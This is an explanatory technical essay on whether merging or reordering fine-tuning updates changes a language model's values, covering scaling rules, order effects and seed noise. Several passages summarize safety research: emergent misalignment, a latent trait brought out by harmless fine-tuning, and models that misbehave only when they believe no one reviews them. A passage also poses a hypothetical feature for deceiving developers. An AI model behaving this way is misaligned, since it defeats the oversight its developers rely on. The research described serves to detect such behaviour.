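# Replacing many small fine-tuning updates with fewer, larger or reordered ones: does the model end up with the same values?

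## What is being condensed, and what counts as the same result

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that already works, usually on far less data than the original training used. Developers do a lot of it before release, and some continue afterwards. They collect feedback from use, retrain the model, deploy the new version, and repeat. Each round of retraining that ends in a new deployed version is an *update*, and the sequence of updates is a *stream*.

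A stream of fine-tuning updates can change more than the skill it targets. Here, a model's *values* are the stances and choices it shows over a fixed set of value-laden questions and situations, such as whether it helps with a dangerous request or what it tells a user who wants to drop a friend. *Value drift* is change in these values over the course of training. A laboratory that wants to study months of drift could save time by *condensing* the stream, that is, replacing it with one whose updates are fewer, larger or in a different order. It could then run the condensed stream in a few days and examine the *endpoint*, the model that comes out. This is useful only if the condensed stream and the full one lead to the same values.

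Suppose a model is updated every five hours for 90 days, for a total of 432 updates. The interval is realistic, since *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company Cursor ships new versions of its coding model as often as every five hours. Each update consists of 1,200 changes to the model's weights, and each change uses 32 training examples, so the whole stream uses about 16.6 million examples. Apart from the interval, the starting numbers are round ones chosen for easy arithmetic.

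### What one update does to a model

A language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes a text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training changes the weights in small moves called optimizer steps, or gradient steps. For each step the training program takes a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model fits the examples badly. It then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which the loss would rise, and moves each weight a little the other way:

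θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · (1/B) · Σ ∇ℓ(θ(t); xᵢ)

θ stands for all the weights together, ℓ for the loss on one example xᵢ, and B for the batch size. The learning rate η sets how far each step goes. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. For a sense of scale, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, taught several models to reason in Greek with a learning rate of 0.0002, a batch size of 32 and a single epoch. On their 59,107 reasoning examples that comes to roughly 1,850 steps.

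Most people train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW instead of the bare rule. These optimizers keep two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients (m) and one of their squares (v), and move the weight by roughly η · m/√v. The averages and a count of the steps taken make up the optimizer state.

Many fine-tuning runs keep most of the weights fixed. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose scaled product it adds to W. At rank 32, which Kirouane and Petrocheilos used, LoRA trains 256,000 numbers for a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix instead of 16 million.

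The loss depends on the kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model finished answers and raises the probability of each token in them. Preference optimization uses pairs of answers and shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one. In reinforcement learning from feedback, the model writes its own answers, each answer gets a score (from a user's reaction, a human rater or another model), and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

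A common measure of how far training has moved a model is the KL divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)), which is zero only when the probability distributions P and Q are identical. It is not symmetric. If P splits its probability evenly between two answers and Q splits it 90 to 10, D(P‖Q) is 0.51 and D(Q‖P) is 0.37. Reinforcement learning often adds a KL penalty to keep the model close to a reference version. According to the appendix of Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026), an essay from a company that builds infrastructure for specialized models, SFT amounts to minimizing the divergence from the data to the model, which heavily penalizes the model for giving low probability to anything in the data. Reinforcement learning corresponds to the reverse direction, which lets the model concentrate on answers it already gives and ignore the rest.

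Repeated fine-tuning poses two known risks to a model's values. One is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning when a model trains on something new. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang et al., 2026) formally describes a setting in which tasks arrive in sequence, each with its own data and loss. The goal is a low total loss over all tasks so far, but the model can train freely only on the current task because the older data are gone or restricted. The other risk is emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In the standard case, cited in *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin et al., 2026), a model trained on insecure code then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code.

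### Three changes that usually come together

Suppose the laboratory picks a condensation factor κ of 12, meaning that each new step or update combines 12 original ones. It can apply that factor to the optimizer steps or to the updates, and it can separately choose whether to rearrange the data.

| Stream | Updates | Optimizer steps | Examples per step | Order of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 432 | 518,400 | 32 | as it arrived |
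| Larger steps only | 432 | 43,200 | 384 | as it arrived |
| Fewer updates only | 36 | 518,400 | 32 | as it arrived |
| Different order only | 432 | 518,400 | 32 | rearranged |

Larger steps save time because many processors can work on one big batch at once, but they also change the calculation. Twelve small steps compute each gradient at weights that the previous step has already moved, while one large step computes the whole gradient at the same weights. Taking 43,200 steps instead of 518,400 at the old learning rate would also move the model less far, so the laboratory has to raise the learning rate, η. How much to raise it is the subject of a separate research literature.

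Fewer updates mean fewer deployments, fewer rounds of safety and quality checks before them, and less time waiting for users to respond. The number of optimizer steps can stay the same.

Reordering the data saves nothing in itself, but it usually happens anyway because training programs normally shuffle the examples they are given. If twelve updates are pooled, the shuffle mixes sixty hours of data. So the obvious way to condense (pool the data, enlarge the batch, train once) makes the updates fewer, larger and reordered all at once. If the final model then differs, nobody can tell which change caused the difference.

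Alignment researchers use the term *path dependence*, which the Alignment Forum post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process. For condensing, the useful measure is how much the final model depends on the training process when the data is held fixed.

### The case in which nothing changes

The full stream and a stream with fewer updates agree exactly in one case, when the full stream is one long run split into shorter ones. Each optimizer step takes the current state, a batch and a learning rate, and returns the next state. The state is everything that training carries from one step to the next (the weights, the optimizer's moment estimates m and v, and the step count). Ten runs of 1,200 steps take 12,000 steps in total, as does one run of 12,000, but with nine pauses in which the program writes the state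 to disk and reads it back. If the batches, their order and the learning rate at each step are the same, the ten short runs therefore end in the same state as the long run.

Inkawhich (2018) warns in *Saving and Loading Models*, a PyTorch tutorial, that resuming a training run takes more than the saved weights. The program also needs the optimizer's state and the point reached in the data, which is why such a checkpoint is often two to three times the size of the model. The training method in *Task Vector Descent* (2026) follows this rule by carrying over the weights, both averages and the step count at the start of each new sequence of data.

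"Exactly" needs a qualification, because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, and tiny rounding differences can grow. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, pretrained a small model twice more from its original seed. The reruns differed clearly from the original and from each other. Rounding errors have far longer to grow in a complete pretraining run than in one round of fine-tuning, but 432 rounds also give them a long time.

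The exact case also saves less than it seems to. It removes the stops between updates but none of the optimizer steps, so training takes as much computation as before. Ordinary practice breaks the exact match in at least five ways.

The most common is probably an optimizer reset. If Adam's running averages restart at zero for each update, its bias correction makes m equal to the current gradient and v equal to its square on the first step. The ratio m/√v is then plus or minus one, so that step moves every weight by the full learning rate, however small its gradient. The full stream would contain 432 such steps and the condensed one 36. *Koopman Operator Identification of Model Parameter Trajectories for Temporal Domain Generalization (KOMET)* (2026) reports that keeping the averages from one round to the next cut the number of epochs needed by a factor of about nine. The smallest networks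 there had 17 weights, so that factor should not be applied to language models. Using a fresh LoRA adapter for each update is a similar reset, since each adapter starts from new random numbers.

Learning-rate schedules cause a subtler difference between many small updates and one large one. Training usually starts with a warm-up, in which η climbs from zero to its peak, and then η declines. In the continual-pretraining experiments of *FIRE* (2026), the second phase of training has its own warm-up over the first tenth of its steps, after which η falls to a tenth of the peak. Twelve short cycles of that shape and one long cycle have the same average learning rate, about 55% of the peak. But in the long cycle, the last hours of feedback arrive when η is lowest and so change the model less, whereas in the short cycles η reaches its peak in every five-hour window.

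Shuffling data across the boundaries between updates also breaks the equality, and so does training for several epochs per update, even without shuffling. With ten chunks of data and three epochs, the short runs train on chunk 1 three times in a row, so it last appears in pass 3 of 30. The long run goes through all ten chunks before repeating any, so chunk 1 last appears in pass 21.

The remaining problem, which is unrelated to settings, is that the argument assumed the batches exist in advance. In a live stream, the second update uses feedback on answers from the version that the first update produced, so the data depend on the weights. A merged run must either use *stale feedback*, given on an older version's answers, or collect new feedback and so train on different data.

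A Baseten essay claims there is "little practical difference" between ten fine-tunes of 100,000 examples each and one fine-tune of a million. It limits this claim to narrow tasks with a fixed prompt and a well-defined output, such as summarizing documents, and reports no experiment to support it. The claim is quite plausible for those tasks, but it concerns only task performance. Two models can summarize equally well and still give different answers to a question about, say, deceiving an employer. For general models, the essay argues nearly the opposite, that every update risks breaking something unrelated.

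### Same weights, same behaviour, same response to training

Outside the exact case, the two endpoints will differ somehow, so we have to decide which differences count. Identical weights would guarantee the same result, but they aren't necessary for it. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) gives a simple example from attention, the part of a language model that relates the words of a text to one another. Attention multiplies a "query" matrix by a "key" matrix, so doubling one and halving the other changes the weights a great deal but leaves every prediction the same.

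The natural way to judge whether two fine-tuned models have the same values is to compare their behaviour on tests. This involves asking both models the same questions, sampling many answers, and comparing either how often they make each choice or the KL divergence between their answers. But tests cover only some inputs, and a commenter on the path-dependence post points out that showing two models are basically equivalent on basically all inputs carries a heavy burden of proof.

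Hahm and colleagues show that a test can miss a trait that later training brings out. They trained two open models on documents about an invented character with two traits. One such character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and also talks people out of their friendships. After this training, the models showed the second trait in 0% of test answers. The researchers then fine-tuned them on harmless examples of only the first trait, and the second appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the character and the model. Models that got the same fine-tuning without the documents still showed it in 0% of answers. The test had only ten questions per trait, with ten answers each, and a better one might have caught the problem, because instructing the model to adopt the harmless trait brought out the other in about half of the answers. Still, models trained on a full and a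 condensed stream could score the same on every question on day 90 and diverge after the next update.

A stricter standard is that two models also respond the same way to further training. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) measures this in five pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaved only when its instructions implied that nobody would review the answers, and ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish it from the other. Both models were then fine-tuned on open examples of the misbehaviour for 100 steps, with only 5% of the parameters updated. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden behaviour learned the misbehaviour faster. Training all the parameters closed the gap, because either model could then learn the misbehaviour quickly. The paper does not test the method in a realistic audit, and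 the hidden behaviours in these pairs were put there on purpose.

Two endpoints can also respond differently to training for reasons unrelated to values. Kim rescaled pairs of matrices in a checkpoint of a small language model, as described above, which barely changed its loss on held-out text. After 5,000 further steps with a fresh optimizer, the rescaled copy had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 24.6, against 20.8 for the original. Rebalancing the matrices removed almost all of the gap. The edit was artificial, but Kim also found that the sizes of query and key matrices diverged by a factor of up to about six during ordinary training of a public model. A comparison at this level should therefore measure how values respond to further training, since a gap in general learning speed is weak evidence of any other difference.

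Behaviour on a broad test is enough if a laboratory only wants to know the values of the day-90 model. It needs the stricter standard if it plans to continue the stream of updates from the condensed endpoint or to predict the day-180 model.

### Seed noise

The same full stream of updates can produce different models, because training involves random choices, which are fixed by a number called the seed. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that in fine-tuning, the seed acts mainly through the order of the batches and the starting values of newly added parameters. *Seed noise* is the difference between runs that are identical except for the seed. If the result of a condensed stream falls within that range of differences, it cannot be told apart from a rerun of the full stream with a different seed.

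Scores can vary widely between repeated runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times and scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on their Greek benchmark. That 7.7-point range was larger than every data or recipe effect they had spent weeks interpreting. Safety scores also vary. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the same small model, trained with the same data and settings, had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

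Repetition shrinks the noise, at a price. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds, then detecting a true difference Δ with 90% power at the usual 5% significance level takes about

n ≥ 2 · ((1.96 + 1.28) · σ / Δ)²

runs of each kind. With their σ of 4.4 points, Kirouane and Petrocheilos needed about 11 seeds per configuration to confirm an effect of 6.3 points and about 40 for one of 3.2. They could afford neither. Turned around, the formula says that three seeds each would reliably reveal only differences of about 11.6 points or more. (The σ itself comes from three runs, one of which looks like a collapse, so all of these figures are rough.)

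The amount of noise depends on the measure. In the same three Greek runs, the share of the reasoning written in Greek was 1.00 every time. Chang and colleagues gave copies of one pretrained model the same safety training, SFT followed by preference optimization, and changed only the order of the examples. The copies refused almost exactly the same jailbreak attempts. We can detect a small effect of condensing with a measure on which reruns agree this closely, but not with one that varies by eight points between seeds.

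All of these figures come from models that were fine-tuned once. Over 432 updates, random differences might accumulate because each update starts where the last one ended, or steady user feedback might keep pulling the runs back together. Measuring the seed noise of a whole stream requires rerunning the stream, which is the computation that condensing is meant to avoid.

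## The case that updates can be merged: matching the learning rate to the batch size

People who fine-tune models professionally often see no problem with merging updates. Baseten, which sees little practical difference between ten small fine-tunes and one large one, calls continual learning on narrow tasks "essentially solved". It argues that companies already collect data continually, so one initial run with enough data often suffices, and they can retrain if the data shift. Baseten expects trouble only with a model that works more like an employee, because nobody can list in advance all the tasks it should handle, and it may get an instruction only once, while a summarizer gets thousands of documents. Feedback about values can resemble either case. Users react to a model's tone constantly, but seldom to how it handled a request to help hide a fraud.

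Optimization theory offers a way to determine the learning rate for merged updates and how many updates a laboratory can merge, which experience with summarizers does not. The theoretical case for merging is also much stronger than the one practitioners make.

### The linear rule for plain gradient descent

Suppose a laboratory wants to replace κ small optimizer steps with one large step on the same examples. Starting from weights θ(0), the small steps end at

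θ(κ) = θ(0) − (η/B) · Σⱼ Σ ∇ℓ(θ(j); x)

where j runs over the κ batches and the inner sum runs over the B examples x in batch j. The large step pools all κB examples, uses a new learning rate η′, and ends at

θ′ = θ(0) − (η′/κB) · Σⱼ Σ ∇ℓ(θ(0); x)

Inside the sums, the only difference is that θ(j) has become θ(0). If the gradients barely change over κ small steps, the sums are nearly equal, and so are the two results when η′ = κη. This is the linear scaling rule, which gives a batch κ times as large a learning rate κ times as large. Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017) give this derivation in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* and admit that the assumption is strong. They add that if it holds, no other learning rate will make the two results match.

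How strong it is depends on how fast the gradient changes. If each small step weakens the gradient by 1%, eight small steps move the weights 7.73 times as far as the first step alone, and the merged step moves them 8 times as far, an overshoot of under 4%. If each step weakens the gradient by 10%, the figures are 5.70 and 8, and the overshoot is 40%. (A second-order error also remains, which depends on the order of the batches.)

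Goyal and colleagues tested the rule by training ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a standard set of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. They raised the batch size from 256 to 8,192 images and the learning rate 32-fold. Training time fell from 29 hours on 8 processors to one hour on 256, with the same final accuracy. The curves of training error over time also matched closely, so the large-batch runs seem to have followed much the same path as the small-batch runs throughout training.

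The rule failed above roughly 8,000 images per batch, where accuracy dropped quickly. It also failed early in training, when the network changes fast and the full learning rate was too high. Starting with five epochs at the old, lower rate and then jumping to the new one could make the error spike, so Goyal and colleagues raised the rate gradually over those five epochs instead.

Fine-tuning should mostly avoid the early problem, since it starts from a trained model. But each update that begins with a fresh LoRA adapter or a reset optimizer brings back a small version of it. Goyal and colleagues found a low starting rate particularly helpful for object-detection models that attach new layers to pretrained ones, which is roughly what an adapter does.

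### Noise, and the square-root rule for Adam

The gradient computed on a batch of B examples is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data, with variance proportional to 1/B. Over k steps at learning rate η, plain gradient descent moves the weights by about kη times the true gradient, and the noise adds a variance proportional to kη²/B. Now merge every κ steps into one, so that k becomes k/κ, B becomes κB and, under the linear rule, η becomes κη. The rule preserves both the movement, since (k/κ) · κη = kη, and the variance, since (k/κ) · (κη)²/(κB) = kη²/B.

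Researchers make this precise with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which describes continuous motion under a steady push plus random jitter. Training with small steps approximates one such motion, and training with larger batches and a properly scaled learning rate approximates the same motion in fewer, larger steps. If both runs stay close to the SDE, they also stay close to each other.

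The rule is different for Adam because Adam divides each step by √v, the recent size of the gradient. When the noise is much larger than the true gradient, √v mostly measures the noise, so it shrinks by a factor of √κ when the batch size grows by a factor of κ. Each step then moves √κ times as far along the true gradient at the same learning rate, so multiplying the learning rate by √κ is enough to cover the distance of κ small-batch steps.

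Others had proposed square-root scaling from experiments, or from analyses of the last stretch of training. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, derived an SDE for Adam with a proven error bound, and the rule follows from it. For a batch κ times as large, it changes four settings:

η′ = η · √κ

β1′ = 1 − κ(1 − β1)

β2′ = 1 − κ(1 − β2)

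ε′ = ε/√κ

β1 and β2 control how slowly Adam's running averages, m and v, forget. The average m covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β1) steps. A merged step stands for κ old ones, so the averages have to forget κ times as fast per step in order to cover the same amount of data. ε is a tiny constant that Adam adds to √v to avoid dividing by zero, and it shrinks in proportion to √v.

### From 432 steps to 54

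Take the stream of 432 updates, simplify it to one optimizer step per update, and let the optimizer state carry over from each update to the next. With the common settings β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the rule gives:

| κ | Optimizer steps | Learning rate | β1 | β2 | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 432 | η | 0.9 | 0.999 | 10 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 4 | 108 | 2η | 0.6 | 0.996 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 8 | 54 | 2.83η | 0.2 | 0.992 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
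| 12 | 36 | 3.46η | −0.2 | 0.988 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ |

In the full stream, each step covers five hours of feedback and m averages over about ten steps, or 50 hours. At κ = 8, each step covers 40 hours, and with β1 = 0.2, m averages over 1.25 steps, which is also 50 hours.

At κ = 10, a single step covers the whole 50 hours and β1 reaches zero, so m is simply the current gradient. Any larger κ makes β1 negative, and m is no longer an average. The rule therefore allows merging by a factor of at most 10, which excludes the factor of 12 in the last row. The maximum factor is 1/(1 − β1), using the original β1, regardless of the stream's length, so a stream that ran with β1 = 0.95 could be merged by a factor of up to 20.

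### What the theorem covers

Malladi and colleagues prove that a run with batch size B and a merged run with batch size κB stay close on average. For any function g of the weights that doesn't grow too fast, the average of g over many runs differs between the two batch sizes by at most C(1 + κ)η² at every matching point in training, where C does not depend on η.

The theorem is about averages over the random draws of data, so the merged run doesn't have to end at the same weights as the full run. It should instead resemble another run of the full stream with a different seed.

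The function g doesn't have to be the loss either. The probability that a model refuses a given request is also a function of its weights, and it is smooth if the network's components are smooth. In that case, the theorem covers it just as it covers the loss. Malladi and colleagues don't discuss values, but I think this is the best argument for expecting values to survive merging.

However, C depends on g, and it can be large for a behaviour that flips with a small change in the weights. The proof assumes a constant learning rate, leaves out Adam's erratic first steps, and treats every batch as a fresh draw from the same data, whereas feedback from users changes over months. It also requires the noise to dominate the gradient. When Malladi and colleagues measured this on small image models, the noise dominated throughout training for small batches, but only near the end for large ones.

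Fine-tuning has one advantage here, because its learning rates tend to be low and the error bound shrinks with the square of the rate. Malladi and colleagues used a peak rate of 0.001 in their language-model tests, five times the rate in Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek fine-tuning runs.

In the tests, ImageNet accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points from about 74% when the batch grew from 256 to 32,768. Scaling Adam's learning rate linearly with the batch size instead caused a large drop. Two language models, RoBERTa-large and a 12-layer GPT, reached nearly the same log perplexity at batch sizes from 1,024 to 8,192. After fine-tuning, the RoBERTa models also did about equally well on most of the language tasks tested, although the researchers tuned the settings separately for each model.

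However, none of these tests came close to β1 = 0.2, the value in the κ = 8 row of the table. The language models started with unusually high β1 values of 0.99375 and 0.9875, so merging eight updates into one lowered β1 only to 0.95 and 0.9, about where ordinary fine-tuning starts.

### How large a batch can get

The rule needs noisy gradients, so a laboratory has to know the batch size at which noise stops dominating. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) proposed estimating this with the gradient noise scale, which is the variance of the gradient between examples, summed over all weights, divided by the squared length of the true gradient. In a batch of that size, noise and signal are about equal. Doubling a batch well below that size nearly halves the number of steps needed, and runs with different batch sizes in this range behave alike after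 the same number of examples. Once the batch is well above that size, adding examples reduces the number of steps by almost nothing.

The *critical batch size* is the matching quantity for a complete training run. Let E_min be the smallest number of examples, and S_min the smallest number of steps, with which training can reach a given loss. The critical batch size is E_min/S_min, and a run with batch size B needs

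E = E_min + B · S_min

examples. A laboratory whose batch is 1% of the critical size therefore uses 1% more data than the minimum, and merging eight steps raises that to 8%. If its batch is already half the critical size, the same merger raises the surplus from 50% to 400%. A stream has a fixed amount of data, so the laboratory can't make up the difference with more examples, and the merged model will simply have learned less.

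McCandlish and colleagues checked the noise scale against tuned training runs on images, text and games. It predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten, over a range from 20 (for a small image model) to more than 10 million (for an agent that plays the video game Dota 2). The critical size typically grew at least tenfold during training, and they expected it to be larger in reinforcement learning with sparse rewards. Both patterns would favour merging in a long stream of updates from user feedback, but this is a guess, since the language model in these experiments was a single-layer network of an older type and was not fine-tuned. Measuring the noise scale takes almost no extra computation, so a laboratory can measure it on its own stream before choosing κ.

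McCandlish and colleagues found that the best learning rate for Adam rose with the batch size to a power between 0.5 and 1.0, depending on the task, and then levelled off. According to a more recent formula by Li and colleagues, the best rate for Adam peaks when the batch size equals the noise scale and then falls. By this formula, if the original batch size is 1% of the noise scale, merging eight updates into one should raise the best rate 2.6-fold, close to the 2.83-fold increase under the square-root rule. If the original batch size is half the noise scale, the same merger should lower the best rate by about 15%.

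Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), who quote that formula in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found that the concept of a critical batch size breaks down when the learning rate stays constant, as it does for most of the training in many current pretraining runs. They trained models of 122 million to 1 billion weights with batches of 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens, all at one learning rate. Early on, larger batches needed more data to reach a given loss, as the formula predicts, but they needed less data to reach lower losses. Batches that were too small could not reach some losses at all. These experiments don't test the scaling rules, because they deliberately left the learning rate alone. But a stream of updates that runs for months at a constant rate is in a similar position. If a laboratory merged those updates without adjusting the rate, the condensed model might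 fit the data better than the original, which would make it a poor stand-in.

### Later work on the rules

*Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) extends the square-root rule to AdamW, which also shrinks every weight a little at each step. The strength of this weight decay, λ, must also grow by a factor of √κ. The shrinkage per step, ηλ, then grows by a factor of κ, which makes up for taking κ times fewer steps. (One of the paper's equations multiplies the number of steps by κ, but its own condition implies dividing by κ.) In the paper's pretraining runs, the best learning rate carried over from one batch size to another with the square-root rule but not without it.

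They also studied longer training, which matters because a merged update is a longer run on more data. With the batch size fixed, the best learning rate fell roughly as 1/√κ when the run became κ times as long. When they used the extra data to enlarge the batches and kept the number of steps the same, the best learning rate hardly changed.

This suggests merging twelve updates by pooling their data, making the batch twelve times as large, and keeping the step count and learning rate of a single update. That recipe is meant to minimize the loss, not to reach the endpoint of the full stream. When noise dominates, it moves the weights about 3.5 times as far along a steady gradient as one original update does, whereas twelve updates in a row move them twelve times as far. A laboratory that wants to reproduce the stream should not tune the merged run for the best loss.

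The most serious challenge comes from *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026), which compared five optimizers on the same 1.7 billion tokens of text, retuning each one at every batch size. SOAP reached the lowest loss for batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens, but at 2 million Shampoo came first and SOAP third. So even a lab that retunes everything can't assume that the optimizer used for the original small updates will suit the merged ones, and switching optimizers adds another difference between the two runs.

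They also searched for a scaling rule that works everywhere, and didn't find one. They tried 216 candidate rules for a language model and 648 for an image model, using Muon, a newer optimizer, for the weight matrices and AdamW for the rest. For the image model, the best rule raised the learning rates by √κ. For the language model, that was best when the batch grew two- or fourfold, but at eight- and sixteenfold it was better to leave the learning rates unchanged and raise the weight decay. In both settings, the best overall rule kept β1 fixed, which contradicts the most drastic change in the κ = 8 example, the cut from 0.9 to 0.2. It also suggests that the ceiling at κ = 10 comes from this particular formula and isn't a general limit on training. Dang and colleagues write the rule with β1 raised to the power κ, which is nearly the same when β1 is close to 1 and never reaches zero. For β1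 = 0.9 and κ = 8, it gives 0.43.

They explain this by arguing that different directions in weight space need different rules. Where the gradient is mostly noise, the square-root rule is right. Where the loss curves sharply and the signal is clear, the best learning rate grows almost linearly with the batch size, so no single learning rate suits both. To test this, they took checkpoints from a language model's training and continued with a batch 16 times as large and a learning rate four times as high, which raised the loss. They then repeated this but kept the small-batch updates in the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions. This removed 35% to 59.5% of the additional loss over the next 1,024 steps, depending on the checkpoint, except at the very end of training, when the learning rate decays. Keeping the small-batch updates in 768 random directions instead changed the additional loss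 by at most 3%. The damage from merging was therefore concentrated in a very small share of the directions, but it is unknown whether those directions have anything to do with the model's values.

### Loss is not values

These researchers all judged their rules by loss, accuracy and similar measures of performance, and most tested them only while training models from scratch. Goyal and colleagues found that the linear rule also holds for object-detection models built partly on pretrained layers, but none of these researchers tested a scaling rule while fine-tuning a language model. The evidence that merging preserves performance is good for moderate κ. The theorem gives some reason to expect that merging preserves values too, but they did not test this.

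A matching loss is weak evidence on this point because the loss is averaged over all the data. Suppose that one training example in 10,000 is a dangerous request with a proper refusal, and that merging raises the loss on those examples by 1, which cuts the probability of each correct token to about 37% of what it was. The average loss rises by only 0.0001. SOAP trailed Shampoo by 0.021 at the largest batch size, a gap about 200 times as large, and the seed noise of most fine-tuning runs would hide a change of 0.0001. The two models would look the same on every curve that these papers plot, but the merged model would be much more likely to help with the dangerous request.

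## The case that merging changes the result: training steps do not commute

The scaling rules all assume that the gradient barely changes over the merged steps. It does change a little, so the final weights depend on the order of the steps, and a single merged step, which has no internal order, produces different weights again. Later training could shrink these differences or amplify them, so they may or may not matter over a long stream of updates.

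The alignment researchers who defined path dependence listed mechanisms that could make it high or low. It might be high if a network can settle into several distinct, stable ways of solving a task, or if a feature learned early works well enough that training never produces an alternative. It might be very low if late training often replaces structures learned early, or if paths of low loss connect solutions that look quite different. The researchers mostly stayed agnostic about which holds, but they described the consequences of each. If path dependence is high, a check halfway through training is informative about the final model, and a small early intervention can have lasting effects. If it is low, such checks and interventions are less useful, but two laboratories with slightly different methods should end up with similar models.

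Condensing a stream of updates is less likely to change the result if training has low path dependence. In one of the researchers' hypothetical cases, a model can develop either a feature tied to deceiving its developers or one tied to accepting correction, but not both, and early training decides which. In a case like that, a condensed stream could produce a different feature from the one the full stream would have produced.

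### The order gap of two steps

Take two batches of data, A and B, and let g_A and g_B be their gradients at the starting weights θ₀. Each batch also has a Hessian, H_A or H_B, a table of how fast each component of its gradient changes as each weight moves. The Hessian is large in directions where the loss curves sharply and near zero where the loss is flat or slopes in a straight line. The product H_B g_A is the rate at which B's gradient changes as the weights move along A's gradient.

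A step on A moves the weights to θ₀ − η g_A. At that point B's gradient is no longer g_B but approximately g_B − η H_B g_A, so a step on A followed by a step on B ends at

θ_AB ≈ θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_B g_A

The same reasoning for the reverse order gives

θ_BA ≈ θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_A g_B

and subtracting one from the other leaves the order gap:

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, proves this with an explicit bound on the remainder, which shrinks with the cube of the learning rate. The expression in parentheses is a Lie bracket, which measures how much the result of two operations depends on their order.

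The same equations give the error from merging. Under the linear rule, one step on the pooled batch at twice the learning rate ends at θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B), the part that both orders share. It misses η² H_B g_A if A came first in the stream, and η² H_A g_B if B did. For κ steps, the missing part is a sum of such products, one for every pair of an earlier and a later step, so there is one product for κ = 2 and 66 for κ = 12. If all the batches are alike, the error relative to the total movement is about (κ − 1)/2 times the fraction by which one step changes the gradient. This agrees with the overshoot computed for the linear rule.

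Averaging over many shuffles does not remove this error. The average result of the two orders of A and B differs from the merged step by η²/2 · (H_B g_A + H_A g_B), and the sum in parentheses is the gradient of the dot product g_A · g_B. So small steps drift, on average, toward weights where the gradients of different batches are more aligned, while the merged step does not.

### A model with one parameter

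Suppose a model has a single weight, θ, which starts at 0. Data A, from users who like blunt answers, pull θ toward +1 with the loss ½(θ − 1)². Data B, from users who like reassurance, pull it toward −1 with the loss ½(θ + 1)². Both losses have curvature 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. A step on A turns θ into 0.9θ + 0.1, and a step on B turns it into 0.9θ − 0.1.

One A step and one B step take θ from 0 to 0.1 and then to −0.01. The reverse order ends at +0.01. The gap is −0.02, as the formula predicts: 0.1² · (1 · (−1) − 1 · 1). If the two steps are one merged step, the gradients cancel and θ stays at 0. With ten steps on each kind of data, the schedule matters much more:

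| Schedule | Endpoint if A comes first | Endpoint if B comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Ten A steps, ten B steps | −0.42 | +0.42 |
| Alternating blocks of five | −0.23 | +0.23 |
| Strict alternation | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Each A step merged with a B step | 0 | 0 |

All of these runs use the same data the same number of times. The model ends up closer to whatever it trained on last, and the longer the last block, the stronger this effect. Merging steps across the boundary between A and B removes the effect, while merging within each block strengthens it. The run that starts with A ends at −0.56 instead of −0.42 if one step at learning rate 0.5 replaces every five, and at −1 if one step at learning rate 1 replaces all ten in each block. A laboratory can therefore get nearly any result between 0 and −1 by choosing where to merge.

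Random shuffles of the twenty steps end at 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.12. The original order ends more than three standard deviations from that average, so a lab that shuffled the data and reran training with many seeds would almost never reproduce the original result.

The example also shows the formula's limits. If we treat each block of ten steps as one step ten times as large, the formula predicts an order gap of −2, which has the right sign but is more than twice the size of the actual gap, −0.85.

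Whether the gap between the two endpoints, −0.42 and +0.42, shrinks or grows depends on the data that follow. If both models go through the same further training on a loss with curvature 1, each step shrinks the gap by 10%, and after 16 steps only 19% is left. If the further training instead has two equally good solutions, at −1 and +1, the first model moves to −1, the second to +1, and the gap grows to 2. These are simple examples of low and high path dependence, respectively. In a network with billions of weights, a shared step multiplies the gap in each direction by roughly 1 − ηh, where h is the curvature in that direction, so differences along sharply curved directions shrink quickly and differences along flat ones can last for a very long time.

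### Adam makes order matter more

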